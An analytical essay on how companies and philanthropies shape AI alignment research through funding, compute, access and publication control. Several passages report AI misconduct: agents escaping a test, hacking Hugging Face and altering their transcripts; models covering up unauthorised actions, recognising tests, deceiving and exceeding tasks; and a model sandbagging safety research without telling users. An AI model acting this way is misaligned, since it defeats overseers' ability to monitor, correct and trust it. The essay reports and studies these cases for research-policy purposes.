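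The companies' papers also have more readers. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. Some of the gap is due to fame, since people cite the paper behind a product they use. But a newcomer deciding what to work on will still encounter the companies' questions first.

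### Jobs, models and computing power

A company can redirect its own researchers far more cheaply than a funder can redirect scientists through grants. Myers found that it takes a lot of grant money to shift the work of established scientists even a little. A research manager at a company can reassign a whole team in an afternoon. The team may object, and good researchers can find other jobs, but those who stay work on what the company has agreed to pay for.

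The company also decides who may examine its models. An outsider can usually send a model messages and read its replies, as a customer does, but can't see the numbers inside it or the data it was trained on. The study by Marks and colleagues suggests that this makes hidden goals harder to find. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could search the training data and look inside the model succeeded, while the fourth, which had only a customer's access, failed. One failure is weak evidence, but it is the result one would expect given the difference in access.

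Investigators ran into a different limit in 2026. In July a group of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, to investigate. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to alter those transcripts, and METR found small alterations in roughly 7 per cent of the ones it evaluated. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

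OpenAI voluntarily invited METR to investigate, and METR published a 91-page report. But OpenAI chose the investigators and set the length of their visit. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has announced a more generous arrangement, which is also voluntary. The company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff.

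Alignment researchers need computing power because many of their experiments involve training or running large models, on the same scarce chips that a company needs for its products. OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for alignment in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to the effort.

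Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had come second to products. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it 20 per cent.

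The promise would have been weaker than it sounded even if OpenAI had kept it. It covered a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, and the company went on buying more. If its total doubled every year, that fifth would be 10 per cent of the total after one year, 5 per cent after two and 2.5 per cent after three.

The team's end fits the prediction well, since its slow research on systems that did not yet exist competed for chips with existing products. The leadership dispute could also explain it. Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Altman returned days later, and a team whose leader has lost such a fight may not last long whatever it studies. The dispute is a weaker explanation for the reported refusals of chips if they began before it, but the public accounts don't date them well enough to tell.

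OpenAI could make such a promise without much risk because outsiders could not check it. Anthropic's *Measurements* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power. If companies published such figures regularly and listed safety research separately, outsiders could spot a broken promise within months.

Companies also decide what their researchers may publish. Heikkilä and Morris reported in the *Financial Times* in 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and begun delaying generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months. One researcher told them the company had stopped a paper comparing its Gemini model unfavourably with a rival's. A person close to the company said it still regularly published work on security flaws. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024 at most of the institutions they studied,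 with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind.

When a company delays a paper to protect a trade secret, it affects which methods outsiders can build on. Blocking a paper because it contains an unfavourable comparison is conclusion bias. Outside researchers can face these restrictions too. According to Strauss and colleagues, companies that give university researchers special access often require them to get approval before publishing.

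Approval can also be informal. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, moved from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to Anthropic in November 2025. His essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) discusses whether people who worry about AI should work for AI companies. He notes that communications staff at both organisations saw it before publication, and that he speaks only for himself. Nothing suggests anyone asked for changes, but most people write a little differently when they know an employer will read the draft.

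### Money for outsiders

AI companies pay for some research that they don't control day to day. The amounts below come mostly from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide to funders kept by Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. They exclude gifts from the companies' founders and staff and from the OpenAI Foundation, because those gifts count here as philanthropy.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, started a fund for AI safety research in October 2023 with a little over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. That was a very small sum for four companies of this size. The fund gave out most of its money in 2024 and 2025, announced its last grantees in December 2025 and now appears to be winding down, with the remainder going to narrow projects on urgent problems. In December 2023, OpenAI and the former Google chief executive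 Eric Schmidt offered another $10 million to outside researchers through OpenAI's superalignment team, which lasted only another five months.

Companies that supply the AI developers have recently begun funding this research too. On 13 October 2026, NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, promised to give British researchers computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, about five times the Forum's whole fund. The gift may cost NVIDIA less than its stated value, because the company is giving away its own product.

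A gift of computing power steers research toward projects that need a lot of computation. It helps a team that wants to run thousands of agents in a simulated network, but does almost nothing for someone who wants to prove a theorem, hire an assistant or interview users. If the researchers find a better question that needs something else, they can't exchange the computing power for it. NVIDIA sells to nearly every developer and has no single model to protect, so researchers who use its chips to expose a fault in one company's model have less to fear from NVIDIA than they would from that company. NVIDIA would be less pleased by a finding that the world should train fewer large models.

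Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, committed $5 million in September 2026 to a fund for research on subjects such as interpretability, oversight and agents that escape from test environments. Part of an award can be time with experts from Mercor's platform, and small companies that sell training data, as Mercor does, can't apply. These terms look more like ordinary business caution than an attempt to influence results. Several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, have also put money into the British government's Alignment Project, alongside many other funders.

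### Interpretability and the 18-month horizon

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had changed direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. Over the previous year it had moved towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

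A widely used method of breaking a network down is the sparse autoencoder. At any moment a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, x. The autoencoder is a second, smaller program that learns to rewrite x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, each f is the strength of that pattern at this moment, and nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers hope each pattern stands for something a person can name, such as a place or a tone of voice. If that worked for everything in the model, they could tell what the model was representing from the list of active patterns.

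Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this method and then gave up the larger aim. It explained why in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, published in December 2025. The team had measured how closely the sum matched x and how few patterns it needed, but found it hard to say what a better score meant. It had also predicted that detectors built from the patterns would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks," practical problems where success would be real evidence of progress on safety.

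The team's main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Lindsey's team found a pattern v in its internal state that went with this recognition and subtracted some of it:

x′ = x − c·v

The number c sets how much of the pattern to remove. With the pattern weakened, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. Weakening the pattern didn't require a complete account of the network, and if nobody had done it, the company might have trusted a test that no longer worked.

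Lindsey gives several reasons for Anthropic's change. The usual way to check on a model is to read what it writes, including its reasoning, but newer models can solve hard problems without writing out their steps. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems and covering up actions they were not supposed to take. A complete account had proved difficult to achieve, while methods that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language were improving. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Anthropic is also continuing some basic science.

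Two companies turned away from slow research within about a year of each other, as the telephone comparison predicts. But their stated reasons are strong. The Hugging Face investigation supports Lindsey's point that tools are needed. Henry points out that METR's report never mentions interpretability, so the investigators relied on transcripts that the agents had tried to falsify. And researchers who expect dangerous AI within a few years would drop ten-year projects no matter who paid them.

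Disappointing results also explain a good part of the change, though people in the field dispute how disappointing they were. One critic who commented on the DeepMind post thought the outcome foreseeable, and had left interpretability off a list of open safety problems in 2021. But Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same units, making it impossible to study the units directly. Cammarata attributes much of this apparent mixing to flaws in the design of one old image model. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 per cent of the units in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, and works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. So this hopeful view of interpretability comes from a company that sells it, while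 companies that sell models want tools for managing them. Selection by funders would produce roughly this pattern even if everyone involved believes what they write.

Some researchers dislike the new standard regardless of what caused it. Another commenter on the DeepMind post expected that choosing projects by their likely impact "steers people away from making important scientific contributions," and asked readers to imagine Newton having to predict the uses of mechanics before he had invented it. Others replied that most progress comes from small steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that interpretability takes a lot of resources and, under the new standard, competes with less demanding methods that only look at a model's outputs. Only work that scores higher than those methods survives, and that work may not explain anything. Speech researchers went through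 something similar when DARPA began to score their programs by word errors. A tool that puts a model's activity into words can also produce a plausible but false account, and people who have stopped studying the mechanism will find that hard to detect.

Little will be lost if others continue the slower work. Some interpretability researchers at OpenAI were still defending the ambitious aim in late 2025, and Goodfire is pursuing it. University laboratories can study the internals of any model available for download, and the best downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones.

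### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the end of September 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

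OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and told *Fortune* there had been a pattern of misconduct, but did not publish details. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

In a letter published on 8 October, the three denied that they had leaked concerns to a news site about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model, or done anything wrong in their dealings with METR. Korbak said the company had told him, in person and not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. He said, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said she was told she had been dismissed for opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT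 department had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good reasons not to describe the offence. Wang's account suggests the three cases may have had different causes. But two of the three people had helped investigate a serious failure by their employer, and the one who dealt with the outside investigators says this was the reason he was given.

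The effect on other researchers doesn't depend on the true reason. The three say that colleagues are now afraid to speak. Since OpenAI has not said what the violations were, its staff can't easily tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are safe, and cautious people will have fewer of them. Researchers who criticise an employer can lose their salary, their colleagues and their access to the models on the same day. The Navy never had this much power over whale biologists. Payne and Clark criticised naval sonar in public and kept receiving naval grants for years.

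### Findings that cost the company something

Some of the evidence goes against the prediction. Anthropic's *Alignment* page includes an October 2026 report on unintended things its models did in tests and internal use, and another on recent cybersecurity incidents. A company gains little by hiding a break-in, since the victims may learn of it themselves, but nobody outside would have known about misbehaviour during internal use. Such reports can help a company's reputation for candour, and readers can't see what it left out, but a funder that mainly wanted reassuring results would not have paid for them.

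In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that, according to OpenAI's head of safety, the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It also reported that *The Wall Street Journal* had described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision suggests that the tests did not exist only to approve products. But the delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, and customers would not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The decision shows that a company will act on bad test results when the fault would also harm its business. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do if the fault hurt only people who weren't its customers.

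Some of this research could not exist without company money. Researchers needed access to the newest models to find that those models write out less of their reasoning. Anthropic had to study Sonnet 4.5 itself to discover that the model could recognise a test, and a small model in a university laboratory might never have shown the problem. The particle physicists whom Kevles defended similarly depended on their patron's accelerators.

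Alignment researchers now also depend on company models as research tools, using them to write code and run experiments. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when a coding task was framed as safety research, and about 16 per cent when a matching task was framed as work on making AI more capable. The paper also reported that the model did not tell its users about the difference.

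## Alignment research paid for by philanthropy

Philanthropies have no AI models to sell, so they can pay for research that developers have little use for. Most philanthropic money for alignment research comes through one organisation, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures. Even without a product to protect, its staff have to choose which research to fund, and few other donors can pay for what they leave out.

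### One donor's share

The world probably spent around $9 million on AI safety in 2017. In 2024 Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations). Its commitments rose to $351 million in 2025 and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

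The table uses figures from Manifund's funder bulletin of 1 November 2026. It leaves out four smaller funders, which expected to give about $33 million between them in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety | Source of money or main interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 75 | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 3 | Its stake in OpenAI |
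| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 18 | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 11 | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100m | 12 | Over a dozen donors; work in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | 10 | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | 2 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
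| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | 1 | Several donors; urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 2 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt; academic research |

The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the organization's own figure because Manifund counts all the money from two funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. When the smaller funders are included in the total, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the money in 2025 and would supply about 54 per cent in 2026. These shares are rough because some money appears in two rows, Macroscopic's total includes other causes such as animal welfare, and several of the 2026 figures are hoped-for amounts.

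The donors are also less independent of each other than the number of funders suggests. Moskovitz provides $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and about $5 million of the first round at Lightcone Commons. On the other hand, Coefficient Giving now advises other donors, and directed more than $200 million of their money across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Having more donors makes its income more secure, but the same staff still recommend the grants.

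### How a grant is decided

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) invited proposals for technical research. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months, with most grants between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants first submitted 300 words about their idea and could expect an answer within two weeks. If the staff were interested, they asked for a research plan and a budget, and aimed to decide within about two months. For a small grant, a short video call would usually suffice to settle the decision.

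The funder's view influenced the research before anyone applied, because its call for proposals included a threat model, an account of how AI might cause a disaster. The funder worried that AI agents about as capable as people might develop goals nobody gave them, and that today's safety methods might fail on systems far more capable than people. Staff could ask applicants to connect their proposals to these worries. A researcher who cared more about biased hiring software had to look for funding elsewhere or describe the project differently, as oceanographers did when they presented their projects as useful to the Navy.

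Most of Coefficient Giving's grants don't start with an application. Its staff usually find projects through their own research, according to Manifund. They have also sped up their decisions, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Staff approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, twelve days after first talking to him. The money is for setting up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staff can check a famous mathematician's record in twelve days but probably can't learn an unfamiliar subject, so fast decisions tend to favour people and ideas they already know.

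American law bars private foundations such as Good Ventures from paying for political campaigns and tightly limits their lobbying. They can therefore fund a study of how governments might restrict AI much more easily than a campaign for those restrictions. Concerns about reputation also affect the decisions of both funders and researchers. Benjamin Todd pointed out in a December 2024 post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, that many think tanks outside the United States don't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. In such cases the researchers turn down the funder, and the work still goes unfunded.

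Staff time is the scarcest resource. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving had three grant investigators on its technical safety team, and they handled over $140 million in grants that year, or about $47 million each. A recruiting appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. When Coefficient Giving (2026) advertised for ten or more grantmakers and generalists, it described itself as "acutely capacity-constrained."

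A shortage of staff favours large grants, because a small grant can take nearly as long to investigate. Coefficient Giving's public database lists 189 grants from its main AI fund for 2025, averaging $1.7 million. For the first ten months of 2026 it lists 75, averaging $3.2 million, and omits several of the largest. Todd thought that the organisation could easily miss small new groups, individuals and anyone who needed money quickly. The organisation has since become much faster, and in September 2026 it passed its programme for individuals changing careers to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants. But a researcher with an unusual idea and a modest budget still competes for the time of staff who could spend it on a $20 million grant.

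### The problems that got money

The 2025 call listed 21 research areas. Staff starred eight as favourites and warned that they would set a high bar for three others.

Most of the starred areas involved making current models fail and studying how. These included finding inputs that make a model do what its developers tried to prevent, testing AI control measures against a model that tries to defeat them, and planting hidden bad behaviour to see whether standard training removes it. Of two more areas, one covered models that pretend to be aligned during training, and the other covered models that hide meaning in their written reasoning. The three areas with a high bar were new kinds of model that would be easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

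This partly made up for what companies were leaving out. Delaney, Guest and Williams had predicted in 2024 that companies would neglect models trained to misbehave for study, as well as designs that would be safe from the start. Open Philanthropy starred work on the misbehaving models. It was reluctant to fund the safe designs, at least the more transparent ones, so a researcher proposing one faced two unenthusiastic funders for different reasons. A company has little use for a design that can't compete with its products. Open Philanthropy didn't require the new models to be competitive, but it wanted proposals to build a model of at least a certain size.

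Seven of the 21 areas were about seeing inside models, and of those, only practical applications of interpretability got a star. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a case for practical work ten months later, and Anthropic's followed in December 2026. Since Open Philanthropy had no model to sell, its choice is evidence that the companies' turn away from complete explanations wasn't purely commercial. The evidence would be stronger if the funder and the companies had reached their views independently, but people in this small field read the same papers and move between the same employers.

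The staff openly described their list as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with," not as a ranking of what mattered most. Favoring familiar areas is a more ordinary kind of steering than pursuing a donor's interests. Disclosing it didn't remove it, because applicants who wanted a grant still had good reason to choose a starred topic, as the call advised.

The largest grants of 2026 give a better idea of which problems get money on a large scale:

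- For AI control and related work, Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years.
- For measuring AI progress, Epoch AI has a grant of $68 million over three years, more than double what it got in the previous four. It runs benchmarks and collects data on the AI industry.
- For field-building, Kairos, which supports university groups and other ways into the field, has raised $50 million for two years.

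Open Philanthropy had also offered money for tests of AI abilities earlier, through a separate call for better capability evaluations that was open at the same time as the call for 21 areas. But its support for the field was uneven. Todd wrote in late 2024 that METR, which he considered perhaps the leading evaluation group, had not recently received money from Open Philanthropy.

The grant to Kairos may influence the field's direction more than its size suggests. Unlike the established scientists Myers studied, people in a training programme often haven't yet chosen a subject. The ideas about risk that their teachers consider obvious will probably stay with them after the grant ends.

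Far less money goes to research on corrigibility, the question of how to build a machine that accepts correction even when this conflicts with its goals. The Corrigibility Research Fund, one of the few funders devoted to it, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round in 2026, and $75,000 in prizes for existing work. Redwood's grant is over 300 times as large as these two sums combined. Other organisations may study corrigibility under a different heading, so this isn't all the money it gets, but the number of applicants suggests that people would do more of this research if someone paid for it.

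### Resolution

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far went to theory, which counts against the claim that only quick, measurable work gets funded. In July 2026 Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, announced the $160 million grant for what it calls rigorous alignment research. That is nearly as much as Coefficient Giving committed to the whole field in 2024. The grant is $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the researchers need.

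Resolution aims to find methods that give more confidence that an AI system is aligned, or to find out what makes alignment hard. A commercial funder would be unlikely to pay for the second result, since a company building such systems gains little from a proof that it can't align them. Resolution also plans no large training runs, so its work won't directly produce a better model.

The grant still reflects its funder's sense of urgency. Resolution argues that theory has become a good investment because AI systems can now do some of it, and because theorists have more ways to check a result than researchers who try to raise a score. A computer can check a formal proof almost as soon as an AI system writes it. Conceptual arguments about what a goal is, or whether a machine could want to be corrected, are harder to check this way. So the grant shows Coefficient Giving will pay for theory, but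 perhaps mainly for theory that AI can speed up.

Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in just six weeks, and Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now. Resolution hopes to add others once it has shown results. Until then, the largest private project in alignment theory could end if Coefficient Giving changes its mind.

Some theorists remain dissatisfied. In a comment on *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, a critic of the organisation described three calls with its staff. The critic came away thinking that Coefficient Giving could fund work on the hard parts of alignment, but that most of its grantmakers lacked the technical understanding to recognise it. The critic's main explanation is that most people who talk to the staff want money for something specific, so the staff seldom have conversations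 that would change their minds.

That explanation is plausible, and it would apply to any large funder. Jake Mendel, one of the organisation's technical grantmakers, has said that when it neglects an area, this is often because it lacks the time or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. But the criticism also depends on the critic knowing which parts of alignment are hard. Researchers disagree about this, and a grantmaker may understand a theorist's view of the problem perfectly well and still reject it.

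### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes." They made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants and less than 10 per cent of any one area, and the foundation said its decision didn't reflect the value of the work. It published no full list. Todd drew up his own, and some of the changes have since been partly reversed:

- Many Republican-leaning think tanks lost support. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work.
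- It stopped funding work on what Todd called "post-alignment" causes, such as whether AI systems might be sentient. It later reopened this area too.
- It left the rationality community, a movement concerned with clear thinking that produced much of the early writing on AI risk. This affected Lightcone, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in alignment theory.
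- It stopped paying for outreach to high-school students.

Todd also listed work that Good Ventures had other reasons for not funding. This included most research on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals. Open Philanthropy considered that research below its standard.

The withdrawal is unusually good evidence of steering because the donor changed while the researchers stayed the same. Todd guessed that groups in the affected categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He had just helped to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and estimated that a project from one of these groups had to look 1.5 to 3 times as good per dollar there as one that Good Ventures might fund. These are one insider's estimates, but it is hard to doubt that the withdrawal made money harder for these groups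 to get. A fundraising post from the research group Rethink Priorities, in the discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, also reported a significant loss of money for digital sentience, though its author called this estimate speculative.

Moskovitz explained the withdrawal at the time by saying that every cause took some of his energy, which he found harder to spare for causes he wasn't convinced of. Money was not the main reason. He also accepted a critic's report that his decisions had a chilling effect on Open Philanthropy staff, but said he had not intended this. If staff don't recommend projects they expect the donor to dislike, those projects never appear among the refusals, so the donor may have much more influence than a list of withdrawn grants suggests.

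In *lukeprog's quick takes*, one of the organisation's grantmakers disputed the charge that right-of-centre groups could not get money. He said millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for groups working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, but that years of searching had turned up only a few good enough opportunities. Both accounts can be true, because the organisation also advises donors other than Good Ventures. It is also hard to know how many opportunities there would have been if people on the American right had expected to find a funder.

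Some of the gaps later closed. Macroscopic lists AI welfare among its interests, and the Astralis Foundation pays for work in Europe and Asia, where many groups had been wary of American money. In 2026 Moskovitz even gave money to Lightcone Commons, a grant scheme run by Lightcone, which Good Ventures had stopped funding. But a group that couldn't pay its staff in 2025 got little help from a fund that opened a year later.

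### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, has different funding priorities. According to Manifund's summary, many of his priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund are restrictions on AI, including certificates for data centres, speed limits, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches. He also wants to support good uses of AI, for example in health care. Open Philanthropy's technical call included none of this, although *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* invited separate proposals on law, company policy and international agreements.

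Tallinn's priorities also raise different technical questions. The fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for inspections in which competing AI companies examine each other's security under independent supervision. These inspections require researchers to work out what an inspector could check without learning trade secrets. A company has little reason to pay for this unless its rivals agree to be inspected too, and a funder looking mainly for better alignment methods might not think of it.

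The fund gives out far less than Coefficient Giving, and it too restricts what it supports. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises its grant rounds, acknowledged in September 2026 that some applications recommended by its evaluators had not gone forward. The company doesn't want to work with people who advocate violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. Few people would object to the first condition, but the second depends on judgement and could exclude some of the campaigners who most want the restrictions that Tallinn favours.

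On 3 October 2026 the fund withdrew its recommendation of a grant to John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, three days after publishing it. Its stated reason, which did not concern the quality of his research, was that he had made public statements it found objectionable and contrary to its values. The fund's donors would not pay the rest of the grant, though he had already received a smaller one.

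A private donor doesn't owe anyone a grant, and most institutions would drop some people over things they had said. But the decision shows that independent researchers' funding depends on more than what their patrons think of their work. Wentworth works in a part of the field with few funders, so losing one is more serious than it would be for someone who studies AI control.

### Money from Anthropic and OpenAI shares

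The next large donors will probably be people who became rich by building AI. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Press estimates in early 2026 put each founder's stake at about 1.8 per cent, so together they pledged about 10 per cent of the company. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026. At that price the pledged shares would have been worth roughly $175 billion, before allowing for new shares that reduce each founder's portion.

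Anthropic's share filing gives a lower figure. In *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, Lichtenberg (2026) used the filing to calculate that the seven held about 1.69 billion of some 16.9 billion shares, or about 1.4 per cent each. They have therefore pledged about 1.35 billion shares. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, those were worth $131 billion, a quarter less than the earlier estimate. The total number of shares has since grown to about 18 billion, so the pledge now covers around 7.5 per cent of the company.

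The pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, and its value changes by $1.35 billion for every dollar the share price moves. It was worth over $160 billion on 4 December, when *Fortune* reported that the shares were about 45 per cent above the offer price. In the filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders may have to wait up to a year before they can sell most of their shares.

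Two other sources are each worth more than half as much. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a fund that it owns. Canelakes also cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion.

Even a small part of this money would greatly increase funding for alignment research. If the founders gave the field 1 per cent of their pledge each year, it would receive $1.1 billion a year at the offer price, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. But they may prefer other causes. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives the effects of AI on workers as its example of what the company's fund might address, and says that Anthropic's research on safety and interpretability will stay inside the company. ABC News' *Anthropic's record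 IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that charities working on global health and animal welfare hope to receive some of the employees' money.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, already owns its shares in OpenAI, about a quarter of the company, worth some $220 billion at its spring 2026 valuation. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. In June the foundation said it was completing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience," which covers defence against biological and computer attacks, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. By 1 November it had not published a list of these grants, so outsiders couldn't tell how much was for alignment.

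Researchers also cannot apply to the foundation for AI safety money. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience team, which has three publicly named members. If the forecast is right, the team will have over $80 million to give out for each of those members, so they will have to rely heavily on people they know. The foundation's wealth depends on the success of a company whose models its grantees may want to criticise.

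Alignment researchers have lost expected funding before. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and some people who had left their jobs to join the field found that the money was gone. Coefficient Giving is increasing its grants partly so that organisations will be ready to use a new wave of donations. If those donations don't come, the organisations will depend on Coefficient Giving even more.

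### Would this money favour technical work?

Some people who want to stop the development of more powerful AI fear that the new donors, Anthropic's founders and staff, will put nearly all their donations into technical research. These donors made their money at a company that builds advanced AI in the belief that safety-minded people should be among those building it. Most people who thought this was a terrible mistake didn't join, so they have no shares to give away. The critics expect the donors to believe that enough talent and money can solve alignment, and that building more capable models helps. Grants would then create thousands of technical jobs, many of them close to the AI companies, while campaigns to halt AI development would remain poorly funded.

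This is industrial selection, as in Holman and Bruner's model, with donors' beliefs in place of a company's preferred method. One of the seven founders, Chris Olah, leads Anthropic's interpretability research and presumably has opinions on which research deserves money. Giving away shares reduces a founder's financial interest in Anthropic more than their power over it. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that founders could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling votes are cast.

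In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That was more than Tallinn put into the main round of his fund that year. But a company can support safeguards that it expects to meet and still oppose a halt that would end its business. Anthropic has also ruled out using the shares in its public benefit fund for lobbying or political giving.

A better reply is that the employees will each decide where to give. About half of them take part in the company's giving programme, and ABC News puts the workforce at 5,300, which makes well over two thousand donors. They can also support political campaigns with their own money, which Good Ventures can't do. Still, they all chose to work at Anthropic, and many will probably take advice from the same few philanthropic advisers.

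If Anthropic's donors pay for interpretability and AI control, older funders such as Tallinn and Moskovitz could spend more on the work those donors avoid. This would help only where the older funders want to pay for that work and can legally do so. It would work well for research on how to verify an international agreement, but less well for a protest movement.

The critics' case also depends on technical research being of little use for restricting AI, which is doubtful. Tallinn's off-switches need engineers, and a government that wants to stop a dangerous model needs tests that show it is dangerous. Evidence that models deceive their users has come largely from technical researchers, some of them at the companies. The critics' worry about who pays for such evidence is more convincing than their doubts about its value.

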